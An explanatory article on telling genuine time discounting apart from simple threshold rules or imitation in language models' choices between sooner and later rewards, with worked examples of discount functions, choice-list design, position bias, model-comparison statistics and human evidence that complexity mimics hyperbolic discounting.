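# Telling time preferences from simple rules in AI models' choices between sooner and later outcomes

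## Time preferences, decision rules and how a model is asked

Time preference is how much less (or more) an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Economists and psychologists study it in people by offering them a choice between a sooner reward and a later one. Researchers now offer the same choices to language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots and a growing number of software agents that act for their users.

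A typical question offers $50 today (the smaller-sooner option) or $80 in 100 days (the larger-later option). If a model chooses the $50, it may have weighed the extra $30 against the wait and decided the wait was too long. It may instead have followed a rule, such as never waiting more than two months, without considering the extra $30. Or it may have reproduced what a human respondent would probably say, since its training text includes much human writing about money and patience, some of it by psychologists. One answer cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a whole questionnaire often cannot either.

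### Discount functions

The weighing explanation has a standard mathematical form. A discount function gives the weight of a reward after a given delay, and the agent picks the option for which amount times weight is higher. *Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024), a survey of how experimenters measure time preferences in people, describes the discount functions that different disciplines prefer.

Traditional economics uses the exponential function, V = A × δ^D, which takes the same percentage off for every day of delay. V is the reward's present value, A is its amount, D is the delay in days and δ is a number a little below 1. Psychologists favour the hyperbolic function, V = A / (1 + kD), where k is the discount rate. With this function, value drops quickly over the first days and more slowly after that. Behavioural economists mostly work with the quasi-hyperbolic function, which leaves an immediate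 reward at full value and multiplies every later one by βδ^D. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces all delayed rewards by the same proportion, however long the delay.

In the hyperbolic form, the two options are worth the same when 50 = 80 / (1 + 100k), which gives k = 0.006. If the model is discounting this way, an answer of "$50" means k is above 0.006 and an answer of "$80" means it is below, but a single choice doesn't narrow k any further.

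The functions make different predictions when both dates are delayed by the same amount. The table starts with three agents who all value $80 in 100 days at $40, so they take the $50. It then adds 200 days to both dates.

| Discount function | $50 today | $80 in 100 days | $50 in 200 days | $80 in 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ^100 = 0.5) | 50.00 | 40.00 | 12.50 | 10.00 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.01) | 50.00 | 40.00 | 16.67 | 20.00 |
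| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.625, δ^100 = 0.8) | 50.00 | 40.00 | 20.00 | 25.60 |

The exponential agent still takes the $50, and would at any distance, because the ratio between the two weights is always δ^100. For the hyperbolic agent the ratio is (1 + kt) / (1 + k(t + 100)), where t is the delay to the sooner reward. This ratio rises towards 1 as t grows, so the 100-day gap matters less, and with these numbers the choice flips once the sooner reward is more than about 67 days away. The quasi-hyperbolic agent flips as soon as the $50 moves from today to tomorrow, since both options then carry the penalty. Not every hyperbolic agent reverses its choice (one with k = 0.001 takes the $80 at either distance), but of the three functions only the exponential rules reversal out.

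Cheung points out that the more direct way to test people for such a reversal is to ask them again when the sooner date arrives. Waiting makes no difference for a model that keeps no memory between conversations, because the follow-up question is identical to the question about today.

### Rules and imitation

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses only part of the information and doesn't weigh amount against delay. A threshold rule switches the choice when one quantity passes a cut-off. For example, an agent that never waits more than two months takes $50 today over either $80 or $80,000 in 100 days. A magnitude rule depends only on the size of the rewards, so an agent that always takes the larger sum picks the $80, even if it would arrive in 100 years. A lexicographic rule compares one feature first and uses the next only to break a tie, like the ordering of words in a dictionary. An agent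 that compares dates first, preferring the earlier one, takes $50 today over any sum tomorrow and considers the amounts only when both rewards arrive on the same day.

On the opening question, the two-month rule, the date-first rule and a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 all produce "$50". Asking more questions of the same kind does not necessarily tell them apart. Economists' standard method is what Cheung calls a choice list, in which both dates and one amount stay fixed while the other amount rises step by step. An agent that waits only for $90 or more will switch exactly once on such a list, and an experimenter can calculate k = 0.008 from that switch even though the agent never weighed the delay. People produce patterns like this too, and there are formal tests for detecting them. Later sections cover both.

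Imitation is harder to identify. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week that fell from 20 cents in one-cent steps. One reply referred to what "humans tend to value". Another defended a switch at 16 cents as "a common pattern in intertemporal choice" and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. Taken at face value, that switch implies a plausible-looking discount rate, with k between roughly 0.009 and 0.013 per day, but the justification is about what other people do. However, a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence of what produced that choice, and the textbook language may have appeared only because the experimenters asked why.

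The difficulty also arises in choices that don't involve money or dates. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) observe that coherent choices cannot show whether a preference belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. They had ten models write descriptions of themselves and gave those descriptions to other models, to see whether the readers would then choose as the writers did. On average, the descriptions did not bring the readers' choices closer to the writers'. When an explicit policy text had first installed the writer's preferences, its self-description did transfer them to the readers, so the readers were able to act on a description of this kind. The researchers do not claim that this settles whose preferences the ordinary choices express.

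### What a stable time preference would have to show

If an agent weighs amount against delay, both should affect its choice. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 declines to wait 100 days for the $80, but it would wait that long for $300, which it values at $150 today. It would also wait for the $80 if the delay were only 20 days. An agent with the two-month rule responds to the shorter delay but ignores the larger sum. A choice list with fixed dates cannot detect this difference, so experimenters have to vary both quantities. Some then plot a choice surface, which shows the probability of choosing the later option for each combination of delay and extra reward. If the agent is weighing the two, the surface should rise with the reward and fall with the delay. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted such surfaces to a range of models and found that most lacked this shape, including several reasoning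 models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Even a well-shaped surface leaves some doubt about the discount rate. In Cheung's example, a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. The person may dislike waiting, or may value a second apple less than the first. In that case, an analyst who assumes that two apples are worth twice as much as one will overstate the person's impatience.

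The same trade-off should also hold on new items. If answers about 100-day delays give k = 0.008, the model should wait 30 days for $65 rather than take $50 now, but should not wait 30 days for $60. Another discount function may predict choices better than the hyperbolic one, which would still be consistent with a time preference. Having to estimate a new rate for every delay would count against one.

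Finally, a model's choices should stay the same under changes that don't alter what is being asked, such as new wording, a different order of options or another setting. The evidence on model preferences in general is mixed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then repeated this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos, with reworded questions, with other option labels and in the middle of long software logs. The resulting rankings correlated highly throughout. By contrast, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that changing the format of survey questions about cultural values often shifted models' answers by more than real countries differ. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences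 of LLMs* (2026) describes prompts that look essentially identical but lead a model to pick different options, mostly for no reason the researchers could find.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high even when many close calls flip. The choice between $50 today and $80 in 100 days is a close call. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that discount rates are stable, since those rates depend on exactly where the close calls fall. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent choices as a sign that a model has several orderings, whereas most earlier work treats them as noise to remove. If that is right, it may be a mistake to look for a single k per model.

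Stability does not prove that a model is weighing amount against delay, because a simple rule can also be stable. "Never wait more than two months" gives the same answer in every language and in either order, and it predicts new items well as long as they resemble the old ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an investment test in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, gave the same answer in both orders at every stated deadline from one month to ten years. A simple cut-off at ten years would produce those answers, but so would correct reasoning about the deadline, because the larger reward arrived in ten years. The order check cannot distinguish between the two. Stability is worth testing first because a claim of weighing fails without it, but separating weighing from a rule requires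 testing whether choices are sensitive to both amount and delay.

### How experimenters put the question

Nearly all of this work uses forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options and tells the model to reply with one of them and nothing else. The template of Mazeika and colleagues labels the options A and B and asks for only the letter. Rios-Sialer and colleagues favour the format because it separates preference from effort and planning, and because it puts the decision in a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. An experimenter can find a switch point by working through a choice list or by homing in on it with a search. Rios-Sialer and colleagues held the sooner reward and the delay fixed and used a search of up to 20 steps to look for the dollar amount at which the answer flipped.

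Economists usually pay human participants for one of their choices, picked at random, to give them a reason to answer honestly. Models receive no such payment, so their rewards are hypothetical. Cheung cites recent analyses in which hypothetical and real rewards gave similar results, but the participants were people, who know what $50 would buy them, so the results may not apply to models.

A model's answer can vary from one run to the next, depending on the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the selection of each token. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, so a 51% leaning and a 99% leaning look identical. At 1.0 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, so repeated sampling shows how strong the leaning is. Mazeika and colleagues asked each prompt ten times at 1.0. With only ten samples, a model that is exactly indifferent will split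 seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. In their checks, the estimates were more sensitive to the number of samples than to the temperature.

When the software exposes a model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token, the experimenter can calculate the probability of each answer without sampling. If ℓ is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", the probability of "A", counting only those two letters, is 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ), so a difference of 2 means about 88%. This works well when the reply starts with the letter. A reasoning model's letter depends on the text it has just written, which can differ from run to run, so the experimenter still needs to sample repeatedly.

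Models can also show position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. In the investment test with no deadline stated, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. The combined figure of 62% looks like mild patience, but most of the apparent preference was for the second slot. Babu and colleagues screen for this bias before they measure anything. Llama-3.1-8b, a small open model, failed the screen because it reversed its choice with the order 78% of the time. The much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed. The same kind of check eliminated 90 of their 200 candidate questions, although they concede that it was stricter than they had intended.

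Mazeika and colleagues ask every question in both orders and average the results, so a model that always says "A" comes out at 50%. They argue that always saying "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the averaged data fit a consistent set of values better, but averaging out a position effect would improve the fit whatever caused the effect. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives a reason to doubt their interpretation. In that study, models had to tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. Yet in the cases where it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its written rationale for the correct choice had identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it is unlikely to have been indifferent between the versions. It is safer to ask in both orders and report the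 results for each separately, since a model can average 50% by choosing at random or by always choosing the same position.

### Why the difference matters outside the test

Suppose two models give the same answers on a questionnaire, and an analyst fits k = 0.01 to both. One discounts at that rate. The other refuses any wait beyond two months and otherwise takes the larger sum. Each then acts as an agent for a company choosing between $50,000 from a quick repair today and $500,000 from a full overhaul in 90 days. The discounting model waits, because it values the overhaul at about $263,000 today, while the rule-following model takes the quick repair. If the later option is instead $51,000 in 59 days, the discounting model takes the $50,000 now and the rule-following model waits for the extra $1,000. The fitted rate mispredicts both of the rule-following model's decisions. These errors grow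 with the stakes, because a discounter will wait for a large enough reward, but the rule-following model won't wait more than two months for any amount.

If the answers were imitation, predictions of the model's choices depend on whom it is imitating. A company that sets up its agent as a cautious pension trustee may get different choices from those the same model made as a generic assistant. A discount rate measured in the assistant role would then be of little use for predicting the trustee's choices.

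## Statistical tests that separate discounting from rules

These tests are easier to follow with invented agents, because the reader knows what drives each choice. Three agents each choose between $50 today and a larger reward later. The discounter uses the hyperbolic function with k = 0.01 per day. The 60-day agent waits if the delay is 60 days or less and otherwise takes the $50. The $100 agent waits if the later reward is $100 or more, however long the delay.

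| Later option | Value today at k = 0.01 | Agent 1 (discounter) | Agent 2 (60-day) | Agent 3 ($100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 in 30 days | $61.54 | later | later | sooner |
| $80 in 100 days | $40.00 | sooner | sooner | sooner |
| $60 in 30 days | $46.15 | sooner | later | sooner |
| $150 in 100 days | $75.00 | later | sooner | later |
| $150 in 365 days | $32.26 | sooner | sooner | later |

The first two items cannot distinguish the discounter from the 60-day agent, because both agents wait 30 days for $80 but refuse to wait 100 days for it. Only the delay changes between these items, so an agent that responds only to delay can give the same answers as the discounter. The $60 item offers a poor reward for a short wait, which the 60-day agent accepts and the discounter refuses. The discounter accepts $150 in 100 days, a good reward for a long wait, while the 60-day agent refuses it. The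 $100 agent differs from the discounter on the first and last items.

The full set therefore separates all three agents, but some other agents would give the same five answers as the discounter. Any k between about 0.0067 and 0.02 produces those answers, and so does an exponential discount of between 0.6% and 1.1% per day. An agent that demands 50 cents for each day of waiting also gives them. Changing only the later option cannot separate this agent from the discounter, because when the sooner option is $50 today, the discounter's equation 50 = A / (1 + 0.01D) rearranges to A − 50 = 0.5D.

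### Doubling the amounts

Doubling every amount makes the sooner option $100 today and the later rewards $160, $160, $120, $300 and $300. The discounter gives the same five answers because the values of both options double and their order stays the same. The 60-day agent also gives the same answers because it ignores the amounts. The $100 agent waits on every item, including the three where it chose the sooner option before.

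People also change their answers in this test, so a change alone does not identify the $100 agent. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) describe the magnitude effect, in which people tend to become more patient when an experimenter multiplies both amounts by the same factor. Most standard discount functions cannot produce this effect with a fixed rate, so analysts usually let the rate fall as the stakes rise.

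Suppose the discounter's k drops from 0.01 to 0.005 at the doubled amounts. The $120 in 30 days is then worth $104.35 and the $300 in a year is worth $106.19, both more than $100 today. This discounter waits on all five items, like the $100 agent. The agent that demands 50 cents a day also waits on all five, because every offer now pays at least 55 cents a day. A change in choices after doubling therefore rules out a discounter with a fixed k, but it doesn't show that the agent follows a magnitude rule.

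Multiplying every delay by ten, while keeping the original amounts, gives a better test of the $100 agent. The discounter now refuses everything, since $150 is worth $13.64 after 1,000 days and $4 after 3,650, but the $100 agent still waits for both $150 rewards. To imitate it, a discounter would need a k above 0.02 for $80, to refuse a 30-day wait, and below 0.00055 for $150, to accept a ten-year one. Its rate would have to fall more than 35-fold when the reward less than doubled, which would be a very strange magnitude effect. Longer delays don't help with the 60-day agent, which refuses everything just as the discounter does.

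### Choice rules that allow for noise

The invented agents never waver, but a language model sampled at a temperature above zero often does. The analysis therefore needs a choice rule, a formula that turns values into probabilities. The one that Ballard and colleagues use for most of their models is logistic:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(V_later − V_sooner)))

V is the discounted value of each option and σ sets how closely choices follow the difference in value. At σ = 0 the agent chooses each option with probability 50%, and at a very large σ it virtually always chooses the one with the higher discounted value. With σ = 0.2 per dollar, the discounter chooses the later option with probability 91%, 12%, 32%, 99% and 3% on the five items in the table. Ballard and colleagues point out that the formula also describes an agent that always picks the option it judges better but misjudges the difference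 by a random amount.

Because σ applies to differences in dollars, doubling the amounts moves every probability further from 50% even if k stays the same. When the options double from $50 and $60 to $100 and $120, the discounter's chance of waiting falls from 32% to 18%. An analyst who compares the raw percentages could mistake this for a change in patience.

A step model describes the 60-day agent, which waits with probability 1 − ε when the delay is at or below a cut-off c and with probability ε when it is above, where ε is the error rate. For the $100 agent, the cut-off applies to the reward. Errors in the step model are as common at 600 days as at 61, whereas in the logistic model they cluster where the two options are worth nearly the same. Some analyses of human data include both kinds of noise. *Waiting for it*, a study of anorexia risk and discounting, uses one parameter for random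 responding and another for how strongly a person's choices depend on the difference in value between the two options.

Experimenters can also start with a regression that doesn't commit them to a discount function:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(A_later / A_sooner) + b₂D

Here p is the probability of waiting and the b's are the regression's coefficients. An exponential discounter waits when the log of the reward ratio exceeds its daily rate times the delay, so −b₂/b₁ estimates that rate. For a hyperbolic discounter, each extra day matters less as the delay grows, so a constant b₂ is only an approximation. The coefficient b₁ should be near zero for the 60-day agent, and b₂ should be near zero for the $100 agent.

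The regression works only if reward and delay vary independently across the items. In the five-item set, larger rewards come with longer delays (the correlation between log ratio and delay is 0.71), so the estimated effect of one can include the effect of the other. The sooner amount also has to vary, because if it is always $50, the reward ratio and the size of the later reward carry the same information and a regression can't separate their effects.

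### Comparing the candidates on twenty choices

Crossing four rewards with five delays in a grid removes the correlation. The next table shows the discounter's choices on such a grid, where the alternative is again $50 today. The choice in the top right corner is a random error.

| Later reward | 15 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | later | sooner | sooner | sooner | later (slip) |
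| $80 | later | later | sooner | sooner | sooner |
| $110 | later | later | later | sooner | sooner |
| $150 | later | later | later | later | sooner |

The likelihood of a candidate model is the probability it gives to the choices the agent made. To keep the arithmetic short, we model each candidate's noise as a single error rate ε that applies equally to all items. If a candidate's best-fitting version gets m of the 20 choices wrong, the best estimate of ε is m/20 and the log-likelihood is (20 − m) ln(1 − m/20) + m ln(m/20).

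A model with more adjustable parameters can fit better just because it is more flexible. Two common scores correct for this, and lower is better for both. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2p − 2 ln L, where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is p ln n − 2 ln L, where n is the number of choices.

| Candidate | Choices wrong | Parameters | ln L | AIC | BIC |
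|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 1 | 2 | −3.97 | 11.94 | 13.93 |
| One cut-off for delay | 5 | 2 | −11.25 | 26.49 | 28.48 |
| One cut-off for reward | 7 | 2 | −12.95 | 29.90 | 31.89 |
| A separate delay cut-off for each reward | 1 | 5 | −3.97 | 17.94 | 22.92 |
| Coin flip | – | 0 | −13.86 | 27.73 | 27.73 |

The hyperbolic model scores best by a wide margin. The single delay cut-off still gets 15 of the 20 choices right, even though the agent doesn't use one. It scores slightly better than a coin flip by AIC and slightly worse by BIC, because the penalty for each parameter is 2 points in AIC and about 3 in BIC at this sample size. Both formulas assume that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, but here it changes in jumps, so differences of about a point are not meaningful. The 14-point gap between the hyperbola and the delay cut-off is large enough to matter.

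The fourth candidate is a list of rules, such as waiting up to a month for $60 and up to two months for $80. It fits as well as the hyperbola and ranks below it only because it needs five parameters. A list of rules with enough cut-offs can reproduce any grid of choices, so the useful test is whether a single discount rate fits equally well with fewer parameters.

These scores compare only the candidates that the analyst included. *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* reports a fuller comparison in people, with five discounting models and three heuristic models fitted to the same choices. When a hyperbola is the only model fitted to error-free choices from the 60-day agent on this grid, it gets 17 of 20 right with either k = 0.012 or k = 0.025. This tie is a warning sign, but readers would not see it in a paper that reported only the best k and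 its 85% accuracy.

### Predicting choices outside the fitted range

A harder test is to fit each model on some choices and predict others. One common version leaves out a single trial, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing trial and repeats this for every trial. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* compares hyperbolic and exponential models of human choices this way. The test is lenient on rules when the trials form a grid, because a delay cut-off fitted to the columns on either side of the missing trial will usually predict it correctly too.

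Holding out whole regions of delay and reward is more informative. Suppose an analyst fits the models on the grid, then asks about $55 in five days, $400 in 100 days and $110 in three years. The discounter waits for the first two, which are worth $52.38 and $200 to it, and refuses the third, which is worth $9.21. The 60-day agent refuses the $400. The $100 agent refuses the $55 and waits three years for the $110. A model with a separate cut-off for each reward cannot predict the choices for $55 or $400, because neither amount was on the grid.

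The region matters because a wrong prediction can also mean that the analyst picked the wrong discount function. An exponential agent that takes 0.57% off per day makes the same 20 choices as the discounter, apart from the slip. But it values $400 in 500 days at about $23 and refuses it, while the hyperbolic discounter values it at $66.67 and waits. If the experimenter had held out that item, a refusal could have come from the 60-day rule or from exponential discounting. Both kinds of discounter would wait 100 days for the $400, so a refusal at that delay is much better evidence of a cut-off.

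### Checking that the analysis can find the right agent

Before trusting the analysis on a real model, an experimenter can test it on simulated agents by generating choices from each candidate with realistic noise, fitting all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and counting how often the true one wins. *The value of confidence*, a study of human learning, simulated 250 datasets for every combination of model and parameter settings and recorded which model had the lowest AIC. It calculated how often model Y won when model X had produced the data, and also how often X had produced the data when Y won. An experimenter with a real dataset needs the second figure, although it depends on how many datasets of each kind were simulated.

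Suppose the discounter answers each of the five original items once, with a 10% chance that any answer flips, and the analyst picks whichever of the three agents has error-free answers closest to the observed ones. This method identifies the discounter outright 66% of the time, produces a tie 32% of the time and picks the wrong agent 2% of the time. On the 20-item grid, it identifies the discounter outright 93% of the time. On the first two items alone, the discounter and the 60-day agent have the same error-free answers, so no analysis can do better than guess between them. These figures assume that the analyst already knows k and both cut-offs. Having to estimate them would lower the success rate.

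Ballard and colleagues simulated choices from 11 models of intertemporal choice with known parameter values, using the items from three human experiments, and checked whether fitting the models returned those values. Recovery was very good for some models and very poor for others, and it also depended on which experiment's items were used. When they fitted real people's answers to different sets of items, the estimates for the same person generally correlated only weakly. They conclude that many published parameter values are probably unreliable. A discount rate estimated for a language model deserves at least as much suspicion until someone shows that it can be recovered from the items used.

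### Slopes, perfect prediction and repeated prompts

A significant effect of delay shows that delay matters somewhere in the tested range, but not whether choices change gradually or switch at a cutoff. For example, the 60-day agent always waits when the delay is 45 days and never waits when it is 90. A straight line fitted to its error-free choices on the grid still falls by 27 percentage points for every 100 days (p < 0.001), which could be mistaken for gradual discounting. The same caution applies to a regression on models' choices about shutdown and restrictions, which a later section covers.

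A discounter with a large σ also switches abruptly, so a sudden drop does not prove that the agent follows a rule. The discounter's switch point moves with the reward, from 60 days for $80 to 120 days for $110 and 200 days for $150, while the agent with the 60-day rule switches at 60 days for every reward. Asking about many delays close to the suspected cut-off therefore helps only if the experimenter does it for several rewards.

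Perfectly consistent answers cause a different problem, which statisticians call separation. In the 60-day agent's data, delay predicts every choice, so a steeper logistic curve always fits better. With the midpoint of the curve at 67.5 days, the log-likelihood is −0.82 for a slope of 0.1 per day, −0.09 for 0.2 and −0.001 for 0.4. It keeps approaching zero as the slope increases and never reaches a maximum. Software then stops at an arbitrary large coefficient with an enormous standard error, and the effect of delay may not be significant in the usual test, even though delay predicts every choice.

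Separation is common with language models because temperature 0 removes the random variation that would normally prevent it. It also affects discounters. If the discounter makes no slips on the grid, σ has no finite estimate and the data only place k between 0.0067 and 0.011. Penalised regression, or a Bayesian prior that makes extreme slopes unlikely, gives finite estimates, but these depend partly on the penalty or prior. It is often clearer to report the interval the data support (the 60-day agent's cut-off lies between 45 and 90 days) and then ask more questions inside it.

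Repeated sampling can instead lead an analyst to overstate the amount of data. Fifty answers to one prompt are not equivalent to answers from 50 people, and they contain no information about other amounts, delays or wordings. If an analyst copied each of the 20 answers in the grid 50 times, the BIC comparison between the single delay cut-off and the coin flip would change from favouring the coin by 0.8 points to favouring the cut-off by about 248, although the copies add no information. Samples drawn above temperature 0 are not exact copies, but if 80% of the variance lies between prompts, 1,000 answers to 20 prompts provide only about as much information as 25 independent answers.

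Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make better use of repeats in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. For each of three economic games, they drew 500 scenarios, ran 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. The repeats show how much a model's answer varies, and the single runs cover more situations. When they split the data for prediction tests, they kept all repeats of a scenario on the same side so that no model could score well by memorizing it. They also calculated uncertainty by resampling scenarios instead of individual answers.

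### Screening for unsystematic answers

Psychologists often screen their data before fitting models to them. The usual method, from Johnson and Bickel, uses indifference points, the sooner amounts that a person finds just as good as the later reward at each delay. Gilroy, Strickland and colleagues (2022) describe its two checks in *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding*. Data fail the first if any indifference point exceeds the one before it by more than 20% of the later reward. They fail the second if the last point is not below the first by at least 10% of the later reward. Analysts have to apply the first check to the raw indifference points, because a fitted discount curve always falls with delay and so can't fail it.

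For a later reward of $100 at the five delays on the grid, the discounter's indifference points are about $87, $69, $53, $36 and $22, and it passes both checks. At 15 and 45 days, the 60-day agent waits whatever the sooner amount is, and at the longer delays it never waits, so its points are close to $100, $100, $0, $0 and $0. It also passes, because its points never rise and the last is far below the first. The checks detect answers that are erratic or that ignore delay, so they don't rule out a delay cut-off.

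The second check does catch the $100 agent, whose indifference points don't fall with delay. But it would also reject a very patient discounter. With k = 0.0001, $100 in a year is worth about $96, a drop of less than 4%. Discarding that agent as unsystematic would exclude the kind of patience the experiment was designed to measure.

People often fail these checks. A review of 114 human experiments found that about 18% of datasets failed at least one, and Gilroy and colleagues note that Johnson and Bickel themselves recommended applying the checks flexibly. Gilroy and colleagues applied both to 1,198 adults choosing between sooner and later hypothetical rewards. On the questions with a later reward of $200, 920 people passed both. When the researchers grouped people statistically by the pattern of their answers, only seven of the 1,198 fell into a group whose valuations rose with delay, so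 most of the people who failed a check were ordinary discounters who answered noisily. A failed check is likewise a reason to examine a language model's answers, but it does not by itself show that the model isn't discounting.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

The methods so far summarize most of the noise in one or two numbers. Abels and colleagues instead estimate a model's preferences together with several ways its choices might depart from them. They tested three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In each round it decided how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common purpose or, in one game, how much effort to put into extracting a shared resource.

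On the preference side is a formula with weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. On the other side are five behavioural parameters: how precisely choices follow the calculated values, how much later rounds count, how often the model looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random. For each decision, the probability of an action a is

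P(a) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε / N

where ε is the rate of random picks, ω is the chance of looking one round ahead, N is the number of available actions, and the two p's are the probabilities under full and one-round planning. Each p comes from a version of the logistic rule for more than two options. The analysis then searches for all the combinations of preferences and behavioural parameters that make the observed choices likely, so that uncertainty about one carries over into the other.

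A small contribution could mean that the model gives little weight to its partner, that it fails to look ahead, or that it gives little weight to future benefits. Using different scenarios partly distinguishes these explanations, but the estimates also depend on assumptions. Doubling every preference weight and halving the precision leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Abels and colleagues require the weights to add up to one. They also assume that the formula includes every motive that matters, and that the model predicts that its partner will follow the rule stated in the prompt. Finally, their priors favour agents that look ahead and choose accurately. Before any data, the expected weight on the next round is 0.8 and the expected rate of random picks is 0.2. When the choices fit several explanations equally well, these priors determine which one the analysis favours. Abels and colleagues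 acknowledge that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

Discounting is classed here as a behavioural parameter, alongside short-sightedness and random error, though an economist would normally call it a preference. The data can't show which label is correct. The discount factor here applies to rounds of a game, not to days or months.

The joint model predicted held-out choices better than four simpler versions, which either fixed the preferences at the values in the AI models' instructions or assumed almost perfect optimisation. When the AI models had no instructions about what to value, they weighted the partner's payoff about as much as their own in standard one-off choice tasks. In the games, however, all three gave the partner's payoff a weight close to zero. If the same is true of discount rates, a k estimated from a choice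 list may predict little about how a model acts over several steps.

However, all four simpler versions are still utility maximisers, so outperforming them does not rule out a threshold rule. The same method could easily miss such a rule in sooner-later choices. If it had only a hyperbola to fit to the 60-day agent's answers, it could estimate k = 0.012 and count the three choices that don't fit as a 15% error rate. The analyst would then conclude that the agent was discounting and making occasional mistakes, even though it had followed its rule in every choice.

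## What people's choices show about rules that look like discounting

Since the early 1980s, economists' experiments have found that people ask for a very high return on a short wait and much less per month on a long one. Most explanations attribute this hyperbolic pattern to motives, saying that people discount the future hyperbolically or that an immediate reward tempts them. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the pattern comes instead from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth.

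### How a hard sum can look like a hyperbola

Few people can say offhand what $50 in seven years is worth to them today. If they approximate, their answers may change too little when the delay changes. For example, someone who discounts exponentially by 4% a month might shift every answer a tenth of the way towards $25, half the reward.

| $50 after | Correct value | Answer given | Yearly discount the answer implies |
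|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48.00 | $45.70 | 66% |
| 12 months | $30.64 | $30.07 | 40% |
| 84 months | $1.62 | $3.96 | 30% |

The correct yearly discount is 39% in every row. No answer is off by more than $2.40, yet the implied rate more than halves between one month and seven years. An analyst who saw only the answers would reject the exponential function, even though this person discounts exponentially. The person also responds to both amount and delay, so a test would correctly show that they weigh the two, even though the fitted curve would have the wrong shape.

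### The same calculation with no delay

Enke and colleagues tested whether people make errors of this kind by using tasks that involve no delay, which they call atemporal mirrors. Instead of "$50 in 12 months", participants valued $50 reduced 12 times, by 4% each time, and payable immediately. The right answer is $30.64 for everyone, however patient, and any other valuation can only lose them money.

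They recruited 500 participants on the online platform Prolific. Each person worked through 18 choice lists about delays, some as long as seven years, and 18 mirrors with the same numbers and one shrinking step for each month of delay. The order of the two sets was random. The delay questions were hypothetical, but answers to the mirrors could earn a bonus. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the set each person saw first, so 254 people contributed answers about delay and 246 about shrinking.

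The two sets of answers had nearly the same shape. In the mirrors, people valued payments too low after a few shrinking steps and too high after many. The implied yearly discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the delay tasks and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps in the mirrors, or 86% as much. (An appendix table gives 5.76 and 5.14, or 89%.) When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirrors, they recovered the 4% monthly rate they had built in, but also got β = 0.85. The mirrors involved no waiting, yet that β would count as strong evidence of present bias in an ordinary experiment.

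Similar averages could come from different mistakes, so the researchers also compared individuals. After they removed differences between types of problem, a person's answers in the two tasks correlated at 0.34. That is high for a predictor of such choices, but it accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The correlation also doesn't show what procedure the two tasks share. People may be making a noisy calculation in both, but someone who always switches near the middle of a list would also contribute to the correlation, without calculating anything.

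Other experiments in the paper support this. After each list, 645 people said how sure they were that their answer matched what the payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers. As the delay grew from about one month to 84 months, the implied yearly discount fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful answers and by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. Another 500 people showed a similar difference when choosing between food-delivery vouchers they had a chance of receiving.

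Another 302 people saw either the amounts or the dates written as arithmetic, with "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" standing for $40, and had 25 seconds to answer. Their average doubt was 35%, compared with 22% without the arithmetic, and their answers were more hyperbolic. The arithmetic and the time limit always came together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### What is left of real impatience

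Enke and colleagues attribute at least 90% of the decline in impatience to errors, because impatience declined only a tenth as much in answers that were both confident and consistent as in the rest. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, put the share at 85%. The calculation assumes that confident and doubtful answers come from people with similar underlying preferences. A partial check supports the assumption, since the same person's answers were less sensitive to delay when that person felt less sure.

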